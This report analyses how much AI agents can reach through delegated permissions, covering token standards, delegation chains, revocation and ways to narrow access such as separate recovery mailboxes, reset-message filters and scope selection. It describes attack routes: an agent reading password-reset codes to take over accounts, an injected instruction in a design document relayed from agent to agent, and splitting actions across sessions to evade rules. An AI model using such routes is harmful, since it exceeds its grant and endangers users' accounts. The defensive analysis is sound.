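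The Azure ranking is useful for finding accounts that cross a boundary the company meant to keep. A bank might have to separate two departments, and an account that can read data from both would deserve attention even if it reached only two databases. But the metric would be a poor guide to how much data a thief could take, because it gives the reporting and audit programs the same score even though one reaches 50 times as many databases as the other.

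Weights can also change the order. If a payroll database that the reporting program can read but the backup program cannot had a weight of 50, and every other database had a weight of 1, the reporting program would score 51 and the backup program 40.

Parisel later added sensitivity to the Azure approach in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Sensitivity can at most double a distance, but each step up the hierarchy multiplies it by four. Two highly sensitive databases in the same department are therefore always closer together than two trivial ones in different departments. A company that cares more about what its databases contain than about its internal boundaries would have reason to reject this ordering.

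Neither definition replaces a reachability calculation. If one of the backup program's databases contained a working key to a payment service, the program would reach that service too. The set-based score would include the service only if the analyst's graph recorded the key. The Azure score would not change, because it is calculated only from permissions in Azure.

### Why a complete answer is rare

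Missing data usually limits these analyses more than undecidability does. Before its breach, Vercel could have built a graph of its Google accounts that included the employee's grant to Context.ai. But it had no data showing who could get into Context.ai's servers, and it could not trace what its customers' keys would open at other companies.

Employees' personal accounts create further gaps. An employee may use a personal mailbox as the recovery address for a work account at a supplier, or save a work password in a browser connected to a personal account. The employer usually has no right to inspect the personal account, and may not know the connection exists.

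Unrecorded keys are even harder to include. A company can search its files for its own API tokens, as Cloudflare did after the Drift breach, but no search is certain to recognise every password a customer might type into a message. Taipale and Lainio also deliberately leave some routes out of their model, including tampering with suppliers' software and any movement between systems that doesn't use credentials.

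Even a company's data about its own systems takes a lot of work to collect and is soon out of date. Heat-ray relied on three data collection systems that had taken several person-years to build. It scanned machines for administrator rights only periodically, so it could miss recent changes. An intruder who controlled a machine could also make it report false information about who administered it.

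Companies could fill some of the gaps by combining their graphs, but they have good reason not to share them. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data they needed was, in effect, instructions for breaking into it. A company without its supplier's graph can still list the tokens it has given the supplier and assume that anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems could use all of them.

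## Tracking authority through chains of agents

An agent that receives access can split its task and hand parts of it to other agents, which may belong to other companies and have their own tools. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks whether such a handover carries the authority of the agent giving the task, the agent receiving it, or neither. Tallam argues that designers would have to answer this question even if agents were immune to prompt injection.

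### What each agent needs

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to find out when a parcel will arrive and add the date to her calendar. The assistant asks a separate search agent to find the date, and the search agent calls a tool that looks through her email. The easiest way to make this work is to give the assistant, the search agent and the tool the same access Ana has.

| | With Ana's full authority | What the task requires |
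|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read, send and delete mail, change her calendar, and sign in to other services as her | Add one calendar entry and authorise a search of the shop's messages |
| Search agent | The same | Search the shop's messages for a delivery date |
| Search tool | The same | Run one search and return the matching messages |

If every system in the chain had full authority, a break-in at the company that runs the search tool would expose as much as a break-in at the assistant's maker. Long chains also make it easier for a bad request to travel. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that harm can spread quickly if each agent passes on whatever it receives without questioning it.

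The right-hand column is much safer, but the shop's messages include its password reset codes, so a search agent limited to those messages could still read a code for Ana's shop account.

### Recording who acts for whom

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), published in 2020, is a standard for passing access along a chain. A program sends a token it already has to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one to use with another service. The new token can name the user and the program now acting for that user, called the actor. It can also list earlier actors, nested one inside another. The search agent's token could name Ana as the user, the search agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one.

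This record could help Ana find out later which program read her mail, but it doesn't limit what the program may read. The scope is a separate part of the token. If the assistant's token covers all her mail, the server can add the search agent's name to the record and leave the scope unchanged. It can also issue a narrower token, but the standard doesn't require it to. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also distinguishes recording a chain of agents from narrowing the authority passed along it.

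Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information. The standard doesn't require participants to sign their own steps, so the service has to trust whoever issued the final token.

The Token Exchange standard has a place to record the original chain, but its rules for maintaining that record are incomplete. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that Token Exchange keeps no such record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems have no common way to preserve, extend and check the record over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do this. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes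 a related gap, the lack of a consistent way to represent actors across different types of OAuth token.

### Restrictions that the holder cannot remove

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time it passes to someone else. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a credential for this in *Macaroons*. A macaroon resembles a web cookie, but before passing one on, any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

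The design relies on message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. If k is the mail service's secret key, the codes in Ana's chain might be

s₀ = MAC(k, "Ana's mailbox")

s₁ = MAC(s₀, "reading only")

s₂ = MAC(s₁, "messages from the shop only")

Each code is the key for the next. The assistant holds s₁ and gives the search agent s₂ with the list of caveats. The search agent can use s₂ to add another caveat, such as an expiry time. It can't remove the limit to the shop's messages, because it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The mail service has k, so it can recompute the series and check that the final code matches.

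The assistant still has s₁ and can still read all of Ana's mail, so the new caveat limits only the search agent. Another drawback, Prakash points out, is that any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key and could use it to create macaroons of its own. This matters little within one company, but it makes macaroons a poor fit for chains that cross several.

Prakash's proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol, uses public-key signatures instead, which a service can check without being able to forge them. Its "invocation-bound capability tokens" grow by one signed block at each handover. Prakash gives this example:

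1. The user's system signs a token that allows searching and email, with a spending limit of $5, at most three handovers and a lifetime of 30 minutes.
2. The agent coordinating the work adds a block for a research agent. It allows only searching, lowers the limit to $1 and gives the purpose as a query about climate policy.
3. The research agent sends the token to a search tool, whose server checks every signature and confirms that the request is within the limits.
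4. The research agent can then add a block recording the result and its cost.

If the research agent added a block that restored email access, the check would fail. The spending limit applies to each token separately, so the coordinating agent could give ten agents $1 each despite its own limit of $5, unless other software kept a running total. The record in the last step is the research agent's own report, which nobody verifies by default. Someone who steals a token can also use it until it expires.

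In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which were of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but missed excessive handovers and handovers without a stated purpose because they had no fields for either. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the new fields work as designed. The system added about 2.4 milliseconds of delay in a task that took 2.7 seconds.

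None of this determines whether a scope is suitable. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that cryptography can stop an agent from expanding its permissions, but that some systems rely on a model to choose those permissions. CAPMAS, for example, selects a scope based on the meaning of the task and then enforces it with macaroons. If the model chose "all mail" for Ana's search, the macaroon would enforce that scope.

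### Adding agents to existing permissions

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the access rules in a central system instead of writing them into tokens. Many organisations already record who may see which folder or project. Ibrahim and Li add agents to those records without changing what people can do. An agent may use a resource only if three conditions hold:

- The agent has received authority, directly or through other agents, from a user who may use the resource.
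- The agent has an active session in a setting, such as a department or project, where this access is allowed.
- The resource falls within what the delegation covers.

To check the first condition, the system computes a transitive closure. It starts with the direct delegations and adds every longer chain they form. If Alice delegates to an agent called Planner, and Planner delegates to DocReader, the closure also links Alice to DocReader. For a permission p on a resource r, the rule is

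allowed(p, r) = H ∪ (S ∩ D)

where H is the set of people who have the permission, S is the set of agents with a session in the right setting, and D is the set of agents linked by delegation to someone in H. The third condition has no set of its own. Designers have to express it through the settings or through conditions on individual delegations, such as an expiry time.

Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent the system allows has an authorised person at the start of its chain, a valid series of delegations from that person, and a session in the right setting. This follows because H contains only people, so an allowed agent must belong to both S, which guarantees the session, and D, which guarantees the person and the chain.

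The theorem does not guarantee that DocReader has less access than Planner. Under the core rules, any agent in Alice's chain with a session in the right setting gets her permission, unless a condition on a delegation prevents it. If Alice could edit the folder, DocReader could too, even if its job was only to read. Ibrahim and Li's example assumes that Planner has issued a read-only delegation, and they leave a formal treatment of narrowing to future work.

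In that example, DocReader opens a design document containing a hidden instruction to push the project's code to production. DocReader has no access to the code, so the system would refuse if it tried to follow the instruction. But Planner may also have authorised an agent called Copilot to change the code. If DocReader repeated the instruction in its summary and Planner passed it on, Copilot could act on it with valid permission. This is the confused deputy problem spread over several agents. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tracking two graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from.

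Ibrahim and Li tested speed on invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but in the largest tests the average check took roughly twice as long as it did without agents.

### A blast radius that cannot grow

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, narrows access at each step. A gateway outside the model checks every action. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway gives the new agent only the permissions found in both the previous agent's scope and the new agent's role. It also tracks a budget for potential harm.

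For the agent at position i in the chain, let Rᵢ be the resources in its scope, mᵢ its harm ceiling, and uᵢ the amount already used. The organisation gives each resource r a score, b(r), between 0 and 1. The agent's maximal blast radius is

Bᵢ = {r ∈ Rᵢ : b(r) ≤ mᵢ − uᵢ}

It is the set of resources that are in the agent's scope and within its remaining budget.

Muruaga gives illustrative scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1 and all three items in its scope. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each handover, so the next agent gets 0.7 and can't use the customer record. If the first agent had already used 0.40 before the handover, the next would have only 0.30 left, enough for only the calendar entry.

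The theorem is that the blast radius never grows along the chain, or Bᵢ ⊆ Bᵢ₋₁. The proof has three steps:

1. Each scope is an intersection with the previous one, so Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁.
2. Ceilings never rise and each agent inherits the amount already used, so mᵢ − uᵢ ≤ mᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₁.
3. Any resource in Bᵢ is therefore in the previous agent's scope and within its remaining budget, which puts it in Bᵢ₋₁.

The same argument applies at every handover. But the blast radius can also stay the same, as Muruaga acknowledges. If a designer's ceilings and roles narrowed nothing, Ana's assistant, search agent and search tool could all have her full authority without violating the theorem.

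Muruaga tested the software on 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. Most of the 3,154 test cases in the full evaluation concern a different protection, the gateway's ability to forbid combinations of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company.

With complete rules, this protection stopped all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the rules, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Another 510 attacks aimed to cause harm directly, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the complete rules, because they needed only one permitted action.

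Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's action into the agent's work. Without protection, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the setting, but none succeeded with it. The protection also lowered the share of users' tasks that the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

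### What the theorem leaves out

The blast radius includes only resources that the organisation has listed. Suppose the list for Ana's assistant contains her mailbox and calendar, and the search agent receives only the mailbox. The theorem holds because {mailbox} is a subset of {mailbox, calendar}. But if the search agent can also open web pages, it may be able to reset Ana's password for a shop that is in neither set.

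The closure from the earlier account graphs makes the gap precise. Adding permissions to a starting set can never shrink its closure, so if R₂ ⊆ R₁, then

cl(R₂) ⊆ cl(R₁)

This is useful because the search agent can't reach anything the assistant couldn't have reached with the same abilities. But it doesn't follow that cl(R₂) ⊆ R₁, because the search agent can reach less than the assistant and still reach accounts Ana never listed.

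Even the comparison with the assistant can fail if the search agent has abilities the assistant lacks. For example, an assistant without an internet connection could pass a reset message to another company's agent, which could browse the web and open the link. Muruaga's gateway would block this if browsing was outside the assistant's scope, but only if all the agent's web traffic went through it.

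Muruaga does not discuss account recovery. The closest the paper comes is its scoring method, which bases part of a resource's score on how many people or systems the resource affects. An organisation could count every account that can be recovered through a mailbox and raise the mailbox's score accordingly. The score would then reflect the danger, but a high enough score would stop the agent from reading any mail.

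In one test, a compromised agent in a simulated bank tried to take over an account by using a tool to change the user's password. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time without protection and never with it. But that agent had direct access to the password tool, so the gateway could recognise what it was doing. An agent resetting a shop password would read a message and then open a web page, both of which may be ordinary parts of its work.

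Besides including the shop account, the list would have to record that access to the mailbox gives access to the shop, and the gateway would have to recognise a reset. A rule against opening web pages after reading mail would block the route within a session, but also many harmless tasks. Muruaga reports that an agent can get around such rules by splitting the actions between two sessions.

Ibrahim and Li's system has the same gap. It can refuse a request for a folder it manages, but the shop would not check with it before accepting a reset code.

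### Withdrawing authority when an agent has several sources

Suppose Ana and Ben share a travel account. Their assistants have each authorised the same booking agent to spend from the account, and the booking agent has authorised a payment agent. If Ana's assistant withdraws its authorisation, both agents should keep working, because Ben's assistant still authorises the booking agent directly and the payment agent through it.

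According to *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), many systems would get this wrong. A system that disables the booking agent and everything below it would interrupt Ben's bookings. A system could also disable too little when a chain crosses between companies. If Ana's assistant were the only source of authority and another company ran the payment agent, a system that searched only its own records might disable the booking agent but miss the payment agent.

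VERA treats each authorisation as an arrow in a graph. If G is the graph and e is the arrow to withdraw, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents linked to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "except those in". An agent loses authority only if every path to it uses the withdrawn arrow. In the example, T(e) is empty.

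A system must calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If Ana's and Ben's assistants both withdrew and the system handled each request separately, it would disable nobody, because each calculation would count the other authorisation as still valid. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of simultaneous withdrawals on random graphs and found that combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The average was only 0.24 missed agents per set, but even one could matter if it handled payments.

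They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Thirteen included an agent with more than one source of authority. In all 320 withdrawals where another source remained, VERA kept the shared agent working, while the method that disables everything below a withdrawn arrow stopped it. Both results follow from the definitions, so the test confirms that the software implements them correctly. It doesn't show how often shared agents occur in practice.

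VERA's rule suits Ana if she no longer needs the booking agent. If she thinks someone has taken it over, she would want it to stop regardless of what Ben has authorised, and Liu and colleagues accept that this requires disabling the agent itself. The rule also doesn't fit systems where several people must approve together.

A correct calculation doesn't take effect everywhere at once. If an agent makes v requests per second, its authorisation remains valid for up to t seconds and news of the withdrawal takes d seconds to arrive, it could make as many as

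v × (t + d)

requests after the withdrawal. At ten requests per second, with t = 300 and d = 60, that is 3,600. Resetting a password takes only a few.

### Standards, products and prototypes

Most of these mechanisms are not yet in general use.

| Mechanism | Status | Effect on a chain |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Standard since 2020 | Can record the chain; narrowing is optional |
| Actor-chain rules (Prasad and colleagues; McGuinness) | Drafts from 2026 | Would make the record more consistent |
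| Macaroons | Published in 2014; available in some products | Holders can add restrictions but not remove them |
| Invocation-bound tokens (Prakash) | Working code and tests | Narrow access and record each handover |
| *Overlaying Governance* | Code tested on invented data | Requires an authorised person, a chain and a session |
| *Bounded Agents* | Code tested on benchmarks | Prevents listed access from growing |
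| VERA | Prototype | Works out who loses authority after a withdrawal |

Macaroons have no formal standard, and Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them. Security Boulevard's *Cloud Series* (2020) republished a vendor's statement that macaroons were available in its Identity Cloud product, but the statement does not show how many customers used them.

The newer proposals build partly on existing software. Ibrahim and Li use OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, and Prakash uses Biscuit, an existing token format. Muruaga presents no data from real deployments, and Liu and colleagues say that tests at production scale have yet to be done.

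Today's agent protocols offer more basic controls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to one another. According to Zhou and Zhang, both standardise how participants identify themselves but offer only broad scopes. A2A supports Token Exchange and MCP includes OAuth as an option, but developers do not always turn these protections on. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication.

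## Ways to shorten the reach of a permission

A well-designed token can stop an agent from widening its access, but it doesn't stop a shop from accepting a reset code that the agent is allowed to read. To shorten the agent's reach, someone has to remove a link between the permission and another system. Owners and services can change how people recover accounts, what an agent sees in a mailbox, what a grant covers, and how access ends after a break-in. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these changes, and most of the changes have drawbacks for the account's owner.

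### A separate mailbox for recovery

In the worked example, Ana's assistant could reach her shop account because the shop emails reset codes to the mailbox it reads. If she registered the shop with a second mailbox that the assistant can't open, permission to read the first mailbox would no longer reach the shop. This works only if the second mailbox doesn't use the first as its recovery address. Otherwise, the assistant might still reach the shop in two steps.

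This is inferred from the graph, not from a trial. The change protects only the accounts that Ana remembers to move. The shop may also send delivery notices to the new address, so the assistant would lose track of her parcels unless she forwarded the notices. She could also miss warnings sent to a mailbox she rarely opens. If she lost access to that mailbox, she could be locked out of every account that depends on it.

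Services can reduce the problem with warnings by letting owners register more than one address to receive them. NIST's login rules (Temoshok et al.) require services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to send notices to all of them, except, in most cases, postal addresses. Ana could then keep receiving warnings in her everyday mailbox without letting it be used to reset anything.

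### An extra check before a reset message opens

Li and colleagues proposed a way to protect reset messages without moving them to another mailbox. Their design, Secure Email Account Recovery (SEAR), works as follows:

1. The website adds a hidden label to the reset message, marking it as meant for account recovery.
2. The mail provider stores the contents and delivers a replacement message that contains only a link.
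3. The recipient opens the link and passes a second check, such as entering a code from a text message.
4. The provider shows the original message on a web page.

The replacement is necessary because ordinary mail programs download every message, and the standard ways of fetching mail cannot protect individual messages. SEAR also relies on digital signatures to confirm that a marked message came from the website.

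Li and colleagues designed SEAR to stop intruders who had taken over a mailbox, but it would also work against an assistant with a read-only token. The assistant would fetch the link but fail the second check, unless it could also read its user's text messages.

The burden on users would be small. Li and colleagues looked at several everyday mailboxes and roughly estimated that recovery messages make up 0.4% of all mail, and nothing changes for the rest. But someone who had lost their phone might be unable to open a reset message when they most needed it. SEAR also works only if both the website and the mail provider support it. Otherwise, the message arrives without protection.

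The researchers built a working prototype by modifying Postfix, a widely used mail server. The prototype shows that the design is practical, but they did not test it with users or against attackers.

### Second factors and passkeys

The best measurements concern second authentication factors. Wang and colleagues opened or used accounts on 50 major websites between August and October 2024 and recorded every way to log in or reset the password. They then combined the login and reset rules to work out which kinds of access were enough to get into an account.

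Of the 50 sites, 49 allowed login with a single factor and 33 offered a second one. The table shows how many accounts someone could enter with different kinds of access.

| What the person or agent can use | Second factor off (49 sites) | Second factor on (33 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 44 | 6 |
| Text messages | 31 | 9 |
| Email and text messages | 48 | 25 |
| The owner's phone, without email | 34 | 23 |
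| The owner's phone, with email | 48 | 33 |

The row for email and text messages together follows from the access rules that Wang and colleagues list, though they do not report it themselves. The rows for the phone are based on the assumption that whoever has it can use its text messages, authenticator app and passkeys.

Turning on a second factor reduces the share of accounts that an assistant reading only mail could enter from about 90% to 18%, although the two figures cover different sets of sites. An assistant that also reads text messages could still enter about three-quarters of the accounts.

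These figures count every second factor a site supports, so an owner who registers only an authenticator app might be safer than the table suggests. On the other hand, the researchers did not contact support staff, and Amft and colleagues found that access to a mailbox was sometimes enough to have a second factor removed.

On 12 of the 33 sites, a single email, text message or authenticator code was enough both to reset the password and to complete the login. A site could fix this part of the weakness by requiring a different factor for the reset, though more owners would then be locked out of their accounts.

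Passkeys aren't sent by email, so an assistant that reads mail never sees them. But all 50 sites had ways to get into an account without one.

Removing the other routes would raise the risk of lockout. A user could lose the only device that holds a passkey, so large providers copy passkeys between the user's devices through cloud storage. The account that controls the copies then also needs protection. Blessing and colleagues consider this trade-off between easy recovery and security unavoidable.

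### NIST's rules for recovering stronger accounts

NIST lets services email recovery codes, but for an account with multi-factor login, Temoshok and colleagues do not accept one emailed code as enough. The owner must do one of the following:

- Supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods (saved in advance, sent to the owner, or sent to a trusted contact).
- Supply one recovery code and also log in with a credential already on the account, such as the password.
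- Repeat the original identity check, if the service carried one out.

Accounts at NIST's highest level follow the same rules. If the owner originally passed NIST's strictest identity check in person, the service must also compare a biometric, such as a fingerprint, with the one it recorded during that check.

An assistant that reads only Ana's mail could not meet any of these requirements. The rules, as worded, count an emailed code and a texted code as the same method, so an assistant that also read her texts could not combine the two as recovery codes. But if her phone number was already registered as a login factor, a texted code might serve as the existing credential, and that assistant could then recover the account.

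Emailed recovery codes may stay valid for up to 24 hours and texted codes for up to ten minutes. The service must always notify the account owner of a recovery. If the only notification address is the one that received the code, the service must also send a letter to any postal address on file, so the owner could still learn of the recovery if an agent deleted the emailed notice.

NIST gives no measurements of how many takeovers these requirements prevent. It accepts that recovery will be less convenient than an ordinary login and may involve long waits. The rules are written for US government services, and commercial sites are often laxer. On 18 of the 33 sites where Wang and colleagues turned on a second factor, email alone could still reset the password.

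### An address of the agent's own

A user can keep the agent out of the mailbox that receives account recovery codes instead of changing the recovery settings on each account. Nylas (2026), which sells email software to developers, introduced a test version of email accounts for agents. A company can set rules for the messages each agent may receive and send, and a log records every rule that took effect. Nylas also points out that mail from an agent's own address is easy to attribute to that agent, and that a company can revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone else.

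If the agent had its own email address, none of Ana's existing accounts would use it for recovery, so their reset codes wouldn't go to the agent. Its mailbox would start almost empty, and Ana would forward only the messages it needed. However, the agent couldn't search her old mail, which people often want an assistant to do. If she set up a rule to forward everything, the agent would get the reset codes too.

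The agent could still receive codes for accounts it opened itself. Barraclough's guide to Nylas's software lists tasks an agent can't do without email access, including signing up for services, completing emailed login checks and recovering accounts. These limits justify giving an agent its own mailbox, but not access to Ana's.

### Reading without a way out

Some mail providers let users choose how much an agent can do. As Mueller explains in *An MCP server for Fastmail*, Fastmail users can let an AI assistant only read their mail, also make changes such as saving drafts, or also send mail. The read-only level protects Ana's contacts from unwanted messages, but it does not protect her shop account if the assistant can also open web pages.

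*Agentic Email* explains the danger using Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside world. One user removed the third element by giving the agent no internet connection, and keeps the agent's drafts in plain text because formatted text could hide instructions from the person reviewing them.

Giving the agent no connection blocks the route to the shop completely, provided the user doesn't follow a bad suggestion in a draft. The argument is sound, but nobody has tested this arrangement. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that a few of their attacks failed because the agent lacked a necessary tool. However, an agent with no connection can't book a table, check a parcel or answer a message by itself.

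### Hiding reset messages from the agent

A filter can leave the agent connected and remove only the dangerous messages. At least two products have documented filters of this kind, which work at different points.

Material Security, a company that protects business email, finds password resets and login links and blanks out their contents in the mailbox. Anyone who wants to read one must first pass a multi-factor prompt. The effect is similar to SEAR's, but websites don't have to label their messages because the software identifies which ones to hide.

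AgentCloak is a program that sits between an agent and a mailbox. It holds the mail credentials and only lets the agent search mail, read messages and write drafts. By default it blocks password resets, login codes and login alerts, which it recognises from 34 patterns in subject lines and 13 in senders' addresses. It also tries to remove API keys from the messages it lets through, which would help protect keys that customers have pasted into old mail.

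A filter like AgentCloak's protects only the mail that passes through it. If the agent also works in a browser where Ana is logged in to her mail, it can read the messages the filter hides. Material Security's approach should cover both routes, since the message stays blank until someone unlocks it.

Both descriptions come from the makers and include no test results. A useful test would count the reset messages the filter misses and the ordinary messages it wrongly removes. Even a low rate of misses could matter, because a site whose reset messages are regularly missed remains within the agent's reach. The filter might miss a message just because its subject line is unusual or in another language. Labels added by the websites themselves, as SEAR proposes, would remove the guesswork, but all the websites would have to agree to add them.

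Hiding reset messages makes an assistant only slightly less useful, but hiding login codes causes more trouble, since the assistant may need one to finish a task its user asked for. A filter that holds the mail credentials is also one more place from which someone could steal them. Users can run AgentCloak on their own computer, but those who choose the hosted version must also trust its server.

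### Choosing a narrow grant

The usual advice for applications that connect through OAuth is to request the narrowest scopes that will do the job. MiniScope, a system published in 2025, tries to identify these scopes automatically. Zhou and Zhang explain that it selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan, and the user then approves the selection.

The calculation is easiest to follow in symbols. Let T be the set of operations in the plan, such as reading one message and adding one calendar entry. Let M(s) be the set of operations that a scope s allows. A grant F is a set of scopes, and together they allow

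A(F) = the union of M(s) over every s in F

The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F). If each scope has a cost c(s), a simple version of the problem is to find the sufficient grant with the lowest total:

minimise Σ c(s) over every s in F, subject to T ⊆ A(F)

MiniScope solves a problem of this kind, using data on which scopes contain others in ten applications. The answer depends on the penalty assigned to each scope, and someone has to decide whether a scope that can read everything should get a higher penalty than one that can change a little.

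*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that choosing better scopes can't fully solve the problem, because a scope allows a whole type of action, such as sending mail, even when the task only requires sending one date to one plumber. It proposes a system called PAuth, which works out the specific actions that a request implies and allows only those. In tests on a standard set of agent tasks and on a separate OpenClaw installation, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

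The result is strong, and such a system could stop an assistant that is looking for a delivery date from opening a reset link. Surapani and colleagues caution that a request may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could ask for more than the user intended. They also note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such tools, and they recommend measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

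### When no grant is the narrowest

Advice to choose the narrowest grant assumes that one exists. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on Google's and Microsoft's published lists of which permissions allow which operations. Google's list covers 23,852 operations in 517 interfaces, and 46% of those operations accept more than one scope. Microsoft's list has 919 permissions for Graph, a service that gives programs access to Microsoft products.

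Xu calls a sufficient grant minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something that the others don't. For example, either of two Google scopes is enough to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
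|---|---|---|---|
| Full BigQuery access | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google's cloud platform | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Xu judged which operations change something mainly from the type of web request, which may explain why a read-only scope includes any such operations. Neither scope is narrower in every respect, so a company worried about damage to its data might prefer the second, and one worried about leaks might prefer the first.

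Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had no single narrowest grant, depending on the type of access, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. Google divides its scopes more finely within each service, so their overlaps less often leave a task without a narrowest grant. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the two lists, so the percentages don't measure how often real agents encounter this problem.

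Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in what they allow. For editing a message in Microsoft Teams, one allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help in choosing between grants, because most competing grants get the same rating. In one case, both grants are rated 4, although one reaches 355 parts of the service and the other 11.

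Xu then asked six leading AI models to choose among grants, some larger than necessary, for 285 Microsoft tasks. The models picked a minimal grant 99% of the time, so they would have done almost perfectly on a test that checked only for minimal grants. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the three in the table and whether the grant included administrative functions.

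In a separate test, where every option was minimal, the models chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% of the time when Xu also told them how many operations each grant allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The operation counts might help people too, but the experiment tested only models.

A software vendor could remove many of these dilemmas by adding scopes between the existing ones. Account recovery would still be a problem, because A(F) contains only operations at Google or Microsoft and none at Ana's shop.

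### Approval, expiry and secrets nobody can read back

Microsoft marks some permissions as needing an administrator's consent, so an employee can't grant them alone. A rule like this might have stopped the Vercel employee from giving an outside product such broad access. The consent requirement also distinguishes between some permissions that have the same rating. In one part of Microsoft's list, Xu found 148 pairs of competing grants in which only one needed an administrator's consent, and Microsoft had rated both grants the same in 90 of those pairs.

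Approval works only if the approver pays attention. Temoshok and colleagues describe attackers who send an account owner repeated login requests until the owner accepts one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts a login method in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve. The user must instead copy a code from one device to the other, which is slower but harder to do without thinking. An administrator with a long queue of requests could also start approving them without thinking, as could a user whose assistant asks before every step.

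Short-lived tokens require less attention, but an agent can reset a password in a few seconds. An assistant that works overnight also needs a way to renew its access, such as a stored refresh token, which brings back much of the risk. MiniScope keeps reusable credentials away from the agent and passes its requests on during a session. SUDP, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, goes further. It has a separate program hold the credentials and carry out only the operation that the user approved. In both systems, the program in the middle has to be working and well protected.

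Services can also store secrets so that nobody can read them back, as Vercel did for variables that customers had marked as sensitive. This includes the owner, who has to replace any secret that gets lost. A related technique ties a login session to one device. The device proves that it holds a secret without sending it, so a copied session cookie would not work elsewhere.

These techniques protect against theft better than against a misdirected agent. An agent that runs on Ana's computer can use her session without copying it. A program that sends payments with a hidden key will still send them when an agent tells it to.

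### Ending access at other services

After an owner recovers a hijacked account, the intruder may still be logged in to services connected to it. Companies could help end those sessions by sending each other messages about the account's security, called shared signals. If Google learned that someone had taken over Ana's account, it could notify her photo site, which would find the matching local account and end its sessions. The photo site could also alert Google to suspicious behaviour. In 2018, Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed single sign-off, a version of this idea. Temoshok and colleagues permit shared signals but don't require them. When a service detects possible fraud, NIST recommends that it work with the identity provider to ask for a new login, end the session or alert support staff.

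A signal would be fully effective only if the photo site ended the browser session, cancelled any tokens it had issued, and undid changes such as a new password or recovery address. Otherwise, the intruder could use whatever remained to get back in. Services also need to arrange this in advance, which Facebook had not fully done before its 2018 breach.

The case for shared signals is good, but it rests mostly on reasoning. Neither Ghasemisharif and colleagues nor NIST measured how much faster these signals would end an intrusion. The benefit depends on how many services take part and how quickly each one acts.

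False alarms are the main drawback for users. A service may look for unusual timing, locations or typing patterns, and an AI agent working for its owner could easily trigger such a check. If one service's mistake logged the owner out everywhere, a minor inconvenience could become a lockout. Such close monitoring also means collecting more information about how people behave, which NIST treats as a privacy risk.

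Signals also work only between companies that are already connected. Google knows which sites Ana signs in to with her Google account, but it has no similar list of shops that send reset codes to her Gmail address. If her assistant had used one of those codes, Google could cancel the assistant's token without the shop learning that anything was wrong.
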